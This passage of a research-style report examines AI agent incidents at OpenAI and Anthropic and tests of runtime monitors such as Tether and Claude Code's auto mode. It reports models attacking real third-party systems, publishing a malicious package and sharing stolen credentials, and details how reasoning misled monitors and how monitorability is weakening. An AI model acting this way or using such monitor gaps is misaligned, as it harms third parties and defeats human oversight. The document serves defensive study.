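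Designers cannot assume the same hundredfold reduction for other agents. The evaluation used hacking tasks, some of them probably impossible, and the payments agent would rarely face tasks like these. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also reported how far the tendency "can drop", which may not be the average effect. Controlled comparisons of harnesses found much smaller differences, and the safest harness varied by model.

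A percentage of the baseline is also hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. OpenAI's description would fit a fall from 60% of runs to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.005%.

The number of agents also matters. If 10,000 agents run independently and each has a 1% chance of starting an attack, about 100 will. Cutting each agent's chance a hundredfold would reduce the average to one, but the chance of at least one attack would still be 63% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others, and hundreds eventually joined the attack. When agents can share discoveries, making each one much safer may reduce the chance of a serious incident by a much smaller factor.

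No outsider has confirmed the harness comparison. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Greenblatt's summary (2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions they did not investigate.

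### A false statement in Anthropic's prompts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluations, where it eventually found four incidents. Anthropic analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve hidden information. In the prompt, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, the model could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment, which neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about.

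The statement stayed in the model's context, unlike a rule lost through compaction, but it was false in the environment where the model ran. Anthropic also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, so only the supposed lack of internet access limited the exercise to fictional targets.

The four models responded differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model usually described the internet it was using as simulated.
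- An internal research model lost access to its assigned target when the environment shut the target down after 24 hours. The model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into another organisation's system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.
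- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. Another misconfiguration had broken the command for doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, but also attacked a third party's machine.

The research model eventually recognised that a company was real and stopped, which Anthropic treated as an encouraging sign in its July report. When researchers later replayed the run from that point, however, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when they offered it a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

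Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It also blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to suit its plan, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

Some of the evidence for this comes from showing Mythos 5's tool results to separate copies of the same model, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions during the incident. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but continued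 almost as often as before. Only a line explicitly stating that the target was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and in 22% of those replays the model looked for a simulated alternative.

The false statement was therefore only part of the cause. Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real, and its behaviour depended more on whether access appeared to be permitted. It engaged with the real site in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% when researchers added a record showing that the business was long established. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Mythos 5 can also act without authorisation when testers give it internet access deliberately, as in a UK AI Security Institute test cited in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

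A correct statement of scope would probably have helped, but its effect could fade quickly. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the latest text in its context, but only 40% of the time if it had taken three more turns since then. The sandbox should therefore also block connections to any system outside the exercise.

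The payments agent could fail in a similar way. Suppose its designers test it with a prompt that says "This is a dummy bank account, and no real money will move." The new host copies the prompt but supplies the key to a live account. The agent then has reason to treat every suspicious invoice as part of a test. Ordinary software can prevent this by refusing to start the agent if the prompt describes a test but the key is for a live account. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented its incidents likewise includes checking every route to the internet before an evaluation.

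A false assumption can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic ran the first three incidents through a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it runs, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the research model's. The last figure may be low because that run looked like an ordinary exercise, which the monitor had instructions not to block.

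Like OpenAI, Anthropic has turned its incidents into new tests. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use because the testing software tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was fake. The results are encouraging, but they do not show what either newer model would do if it mistook a real system for a simulation.

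### Who noticed, and what they knew

| Case | Assumption that failed | Who noticed | Information they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Existing tests would reveal how the model behaved on long tasks | OpenAI staff, during limited use | The model's actions and reasoning in monitored sessions |
| Hugging Face incident | The sandboxes would isolate the agents without production safeguards | Hugging Face detected the break-in, and OpenAI later linked it to its agents | Hugging Face had evidence from its own systems; OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and the credentials they had taken |
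| Anthropic's evaluations | The test environment had no internet access | Anthropic, in a later review | Full transcripts of the runs |

OpenAI found the long-running model's failures during use because people were already watching a small deployment. Anthropic had the transcripts of its incidents but did not examine them for this problem until another company's disclosure prompted it to. In July, it reached two of the three organisations it then knew were affected, and neither had detected the activity. In August, it found the earliest incident, which had happened in January.

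Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence about the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. It announced the break-in on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The attack's connection to OpenAI became clear on July 20, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

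The evidence about an exported agent would be similarly split between the host and the designers. The host would see the $900 payment and hold the logs, while the designers would know which tests the agent had passed and why the approval rule existed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. The contract for the payments agent would have to specify which company keeps each of these and whom the host should call when a payment looks wrong.

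## Tests of runtime monitors that lack the designers' context

If the payments agent's host installs a runtime monitor, the monitor can use only the evidence the host has. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well the available evidence reveals a system's behaviour and whether that behaviour is intended. The host's logs may show what the agent is doing, but they do not show what its designers intended.

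### What a monitor needs from design time

A monitor needs to know the rule it checks. If the host doesn't know the $500 limit, it has to guess one. If it copies a $1,000 limit from another agent, the $900 payment goes through without an alert. If it asks for approval of every payment, the manager has to review dozens of small ones.

The monitor also needs the rule's purpose and exceptions. A monitor that has only the text of the $500 rule raises an alert about the rent every month, even though the rent has standing approval, and misses a $900 invoice split into two payments of $450. Somebody who knew that the designers wanted a person involved in every large purchase would treat the rent as routine and the split invoice as a breach.

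Normal behaviour is harder to write down. The payments agent may pay five invoices on most days and forty on the last working day of the month, and a monitor with no record of that pattern could mistake it for an attack. *Proactive Runtime Enforcement of LLM Agent Safety via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a monitor that learns such patterns from recorded runs. It reduces each run to a series of states, estimates how often one state leads to another, and calculates the chance that the current run will reach an unsafe state. If that chance exceeds a set threshold, the monitor can stop the agent, ask the user, or have a language model assess the situation. The designers' test runs could supply the recordings, but the estimates may be wrong for a host with different suppliers and habits. If the monitor learns from the host's first month instead, it will learn any fraud already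 under way as normal.

Finally, the monitor needs information about who may authorise a change. Otherwise it may keep enforcing the $500 limit after the finance manager raises it, or accept a new limit from a salesperson.

Designers also decide what evidence an agent's runs will leave. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, describe how users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor search queries, the choice of sources or failing tools until they began recording each run in detail. A host that receives an agent without such recording may be unable to add it.

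### Checking one action, a sequence or a whole run

The simplest monitors check one proposed action at a time. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) builds rules from a triggering event, a condition and a response. For example, the trigger is a financial transaction, the condition is an amount above a threshold, and the response is a request for user confirmation. A rule like this would catch the $900 payment and is easy to read. But if it checks only the current payment, it will require confirmation even when the manager approved the invoice an hour earlier.

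Other monitors check conditions over a sequence of events, as some gates compiled from written rules do when they look for an earlier approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* writes such conditions in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events. In its notation, a rule for the payments agent could be:

```
pay(i, a) AND a > 500
    AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] approved(i, a))
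```

The formula describes a violation. In it, `i` is an invoice, `a` is an amount, and `ONCE[0,24]` means "at some time in the last 24 hours". Suppose the manager approves invoice 114 for $900 at 9:00 on Monday. If the agent pays it at 15:00 that day, the monitor raises no alert. It raises one if the agent waits until 10:00 on Tuesday, because the approval is then 25 hours old, or if the agent pays $950, because nobody approved that amount.

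The researchers tested three timed rules of this general kind on logs they wrote themselves. The tests show that software can evaluate these rules, but they don't measure how often real agents break them.

A language model can instead judge the whole trajectory, as OpenAI's trajectory monitor does. It can read the invoices and emails as well as the payments, so it might notice that a supplier's explanation for a new bank account makes no sense, even if nobody has written a formula to check for that. However, its verdict depends on what it knows about the company and may change if it judges the same run twice. It also cannot stop a payment if it reads the trajectory only after the run has ended.

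### Tether, a monitor that remembers earlier actions

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two US universities published *Tether* in November 2026. Tether checks agents that work through a command line. It is stateful, meaning earlier actions change a stored record that affects later decisions.

In the researchers' example, an agent may read a sensitive inventory file and may upload a harmless status report to an outside website, but it must not send the inventory there. The agent takes three steps:

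1. It uploads the report. The report has the label "public", so Tether allows the upload.
2. It copies the inventory into the report file. Tether allows this too, but changes the report's label to "sensitive".
3. It runs exactly the same upload command as before. Tether now blocks it.

A monitor that judged each command alone would have to treat the two uploads alike.

A command's text often does not show what it will do, because even a short script can open files and contact websites. Tether therefore runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system, traces its requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. It uses the trace to infer a list of basic actions, such as read, copy and upload, and compares them with the policy. If the policy permits all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

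The trace does not always show whether information moved from one file to another. If a script reads one file and then writes a second, Tether treats the first file's contents as copied to the second. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms.

The test policy has 24 rules. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove seven properties of it for runs of any length, including that data with the label "secret" never reaches an outside host. The proofs assume that Tether infers the basic actions correctly, which the researchers tested separately by having a model try to defeat the system. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the researchers repaired the faults it exposed.

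### Tether's results and the value of the policy text

The main tests replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks. The harmless runs contained only an ordinary task, and the attack runs added a harmful side task. For comparison, the researchers gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges proposed actions. They tested it once with its default rules and once with the text of Tether's policy.

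| Monitor | Attack runs stopped, of 344 | Harmless runs flagged, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, with Tether's policy text | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The last two rows give some of the most direct evidence on what a monitor loses without the designers' context. Adding the policy, which lists the permitted files and hosts for each task, cut false alarms by almost two thirds. Many of the original false alarms were about file edits that the task description explicitly allowed. But the model missed more attacks with the policy (37) than without it (29), partly because it applied the list of permitted hosts inconsistently.

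Tether's perfect detection score in the table covers only runs in which Tether could observe and model every action. The researchers report that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make, such as whether an edit to a permitted file is malicious. The 199 attack runs from the smaller benchmark also shared only four harmful side tasks, so they are not independent tests.

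Tether also had a lot of context. The researchers set its labels and permitted hosts from each task's description, and they refined the policy by running it on benchmark traces. Anyone hosting an unfamiliar agent without task descriptions should expect more false alarms.

Even the count of 74 false alarms depends on what the designers wanted. In 50 of these runs, the agent edited a protected file that the task had not asked it to change, and in 7 it contacted an undeclared host. The researchers think Tether was right to refuse in both situations. The other 17 are clearer mistakes, in which Tether blocked later actions because a broad search command had opened sensitive files, without necessarily using their contents. If only those 17 count, the false-alarm rate is 1.1%.

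Tether would only partly suit the payments agent, because it does not yet model what happens inside a database, where most companies keep their accounts. It can block the agent's connection to the database, but it cannot distinguish a correct supplier update from a fraudulent one.

### Generic rules that fire on harmless runs

A host without the designers' rules could fall back on general ones. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested five such rules, which require approval before an agent deletes something, switches off a protection, commits money, sends data out, or changes a device or setting. The researchers replayed recorded GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions. The rules fired on 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the underlying false-alarm rate could plausibly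 be from 22.0% to 37.8%.

In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. The main problem was the lack of approvals in the data rather than the rules themselves. AgentDojo gives its agents one user message and no way to ask for approval, so none of its 6,899 GPT-4o runs contains an approval. A rule that requires approval before a payment therefore fires on every payment.

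A small amount of context reduced false alarms. When the researchers replaced the general payment rule with one that fired only on payees absent from earlier account data, false alarms in banking fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The reduction in false alarms was firmer across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models, where the new rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged and flagged no additional ones.

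Approvals do appear in logs when a user is present to give them. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission from the user before the agent changes anything. The researchers propose that every log entry have twelve fields, including the time, the recipient, an approval identifier, and the state before and after the action. The harness has all this information when it calls a tool, so designers could have it record the fields before export.

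### How many alerts are right when violations are rare

A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is worse in practice than it may sound, because most runs contain no violation. Suppose the payments agent completes 1,000 runs, 10 of which break a rule, and the monitor detects 90% of violations. The false-alarm rate comes from the AgentDojo study, while the violation and detection rates are assumptions.

- True alerts: 10 × 90% = 9
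- False alerts: 990 × 29.3% ≈ 290

Only 9 of about 299 alerts, or 3%, flag actual violations. If a clerk spends five minutes on each alert, finding those nine takes about 25 hours. If the monitor blocks runs instead of reporting them, it stops about 290 harmless ones. The researchers therefore recommend using their general rules to choose which runs a person should review, not to block runs.

The same calculation with the rates from Tether's tests gives better results, but false alerts still outnumber true ones.

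| Monitor | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic rules, with 90% detection assumed | 9 | about 290 | 3% |
| Auto mode, default rules | about 9 | about 96 | 9% |
| Auto mode, with policy text | about 9 | about 35 | 20% |
| Tether | 10 | about 47 | 18% |

(The last three rows borrow rates from coding tasks, so they only illustrate what might happen with payments.)

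If a monitor has a 90% detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for half its alerts to be correct. Reaching that rate takes repeated adjustment by people who can recognise a false alarm. AISI revised a monitor for cheating in its own evaluations several times to reduce false positives and checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand. It still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. The payments agent's host may have nobody who can make those adjustments.

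### Blocking actions because information has changed

An agent may read a record, plan, and act after somebody has changed the record. A cautious monitor could block every such action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how often blocking would be right. It cites the 29.3% result as an example of false positives in runtime checks, and its own experiment examines the drawbacks of reacting to harmless changes.

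Suppose the payments agent reads that the manager has approved a $900 invoice. Before the agent pays, either a clerk adds a comment to the invoice or the manager withdraws her approval. Both events make the agent's information outdated, but only the withdrawal makes the payment wrong.

Zheng and colleagues built 16 infrastructure tasks of this kind, such as granting an approved role, on a working database. They compared three guards that each ran a check as the change took effect. In 1,600 trials the intervening change made the action unsafe, and in another 1,600 it was harmless. All three guards prevented every unsafe action in these trials.

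| The guard blocks an action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Share of blocks that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | 50% |
| The record the agent read has changed | 80% | 56% |
| A stated safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 100% |

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the percentages in the last column would differ where the mix is different. If 95 of every 100 changes at the payments agent's host were harmless comments, a guard that reacted to every change would be right only 5% of the time.

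The safety-condition guard seems clearly best, but only for conditions that somebody has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested the guards on five hazards missing from the list, including an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The safety-condition guard let the unsafe action through in every trial. The two cruder guards stopped three of the five hazards, because those three happened to change the record. A host that does not know the designers' conditions may therefore prefer a guard that blocks too often, at least for irreversible payments.

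Safety also depends on where the monitor gets its facts. When the guard took the record's version number from the model's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe changes, mostly because some of the small open models misreported the number. No decisions did when the software used its own log of what the agent had read.

Context also affects what the agent does after a block. When agents were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, they retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time. The rate fell to 26.6% when they received the current record, to 5.2% when they were also told that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when they were told which one. Explaining a refusal therefore reduces repeat attempts, but someone has to write the precondition down first.

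### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Some of the missing context might come from the agent's own chain of thought. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a typical setup has one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. The payments agent might write "the manager approved this last month, so I will treat it as approved", which would give a monitor more context than the payment alone.

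This source of evidence is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's pre-release tests, which indicate that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated. Frontier models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

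The loss matters most where actions alone reveal little. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. An unapproved $900 payment appears in the bank record whatever the agent wrote. But if the agent delays a payment because it has learned that the company secretly plans to drop the supplier, its reasoning may be the only sign of a problem. Reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as it did in Anthropic's incidents, where the monitor flagged far more actions after researchers removed the reasoning.

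### Which lost controls a monitor can replace

A monitor can replace a lost control when the rule is clear, the facts are in records that the agent cannot alter, and the check happens before the action takes effect. If an export drops the approval hook, a monitor in front of the payment tool can require approval again. If compaction removes the $500 rule from the agent's context, the monitor still has its own copy. It can also add up payments to catch a split invoice, or confirm that an approval is still valid at the moment of payment. In each case, the monitor restores the enforcement that the agent lost, but the designers still have to supply the rule.

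Other losses show up only after some harm. If the monitor's supplier list is out of date, a wrong payment may go unnoticed until somebody checks the accounts. A change in the hosted model's behaviour may become visible only over many runs, and only if the designers recorded how the agent behaved before. Researchers have studied such problems relatively little. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that 14 dealt mainly with whether an agent stays valid over time, compared with 105 on its behaviour in evaluations.

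In the AgentDojo replays, the general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, typically one call earlier. They fired only at that call in 17.7% and never in 29.9%. Software that can hold a payment could act on a warning one call ahead, but a manager who reads her messages twice a day would see it too late.

Some questions have no answer in the host's records, such as whether a familiar supplier with a new bank account still counts as known. A more capable model might guess better, but it would still be guessing at a decision that belongs to the company. The monitor can hold the payment and ask, if the designers have named someone with the authority to answer.
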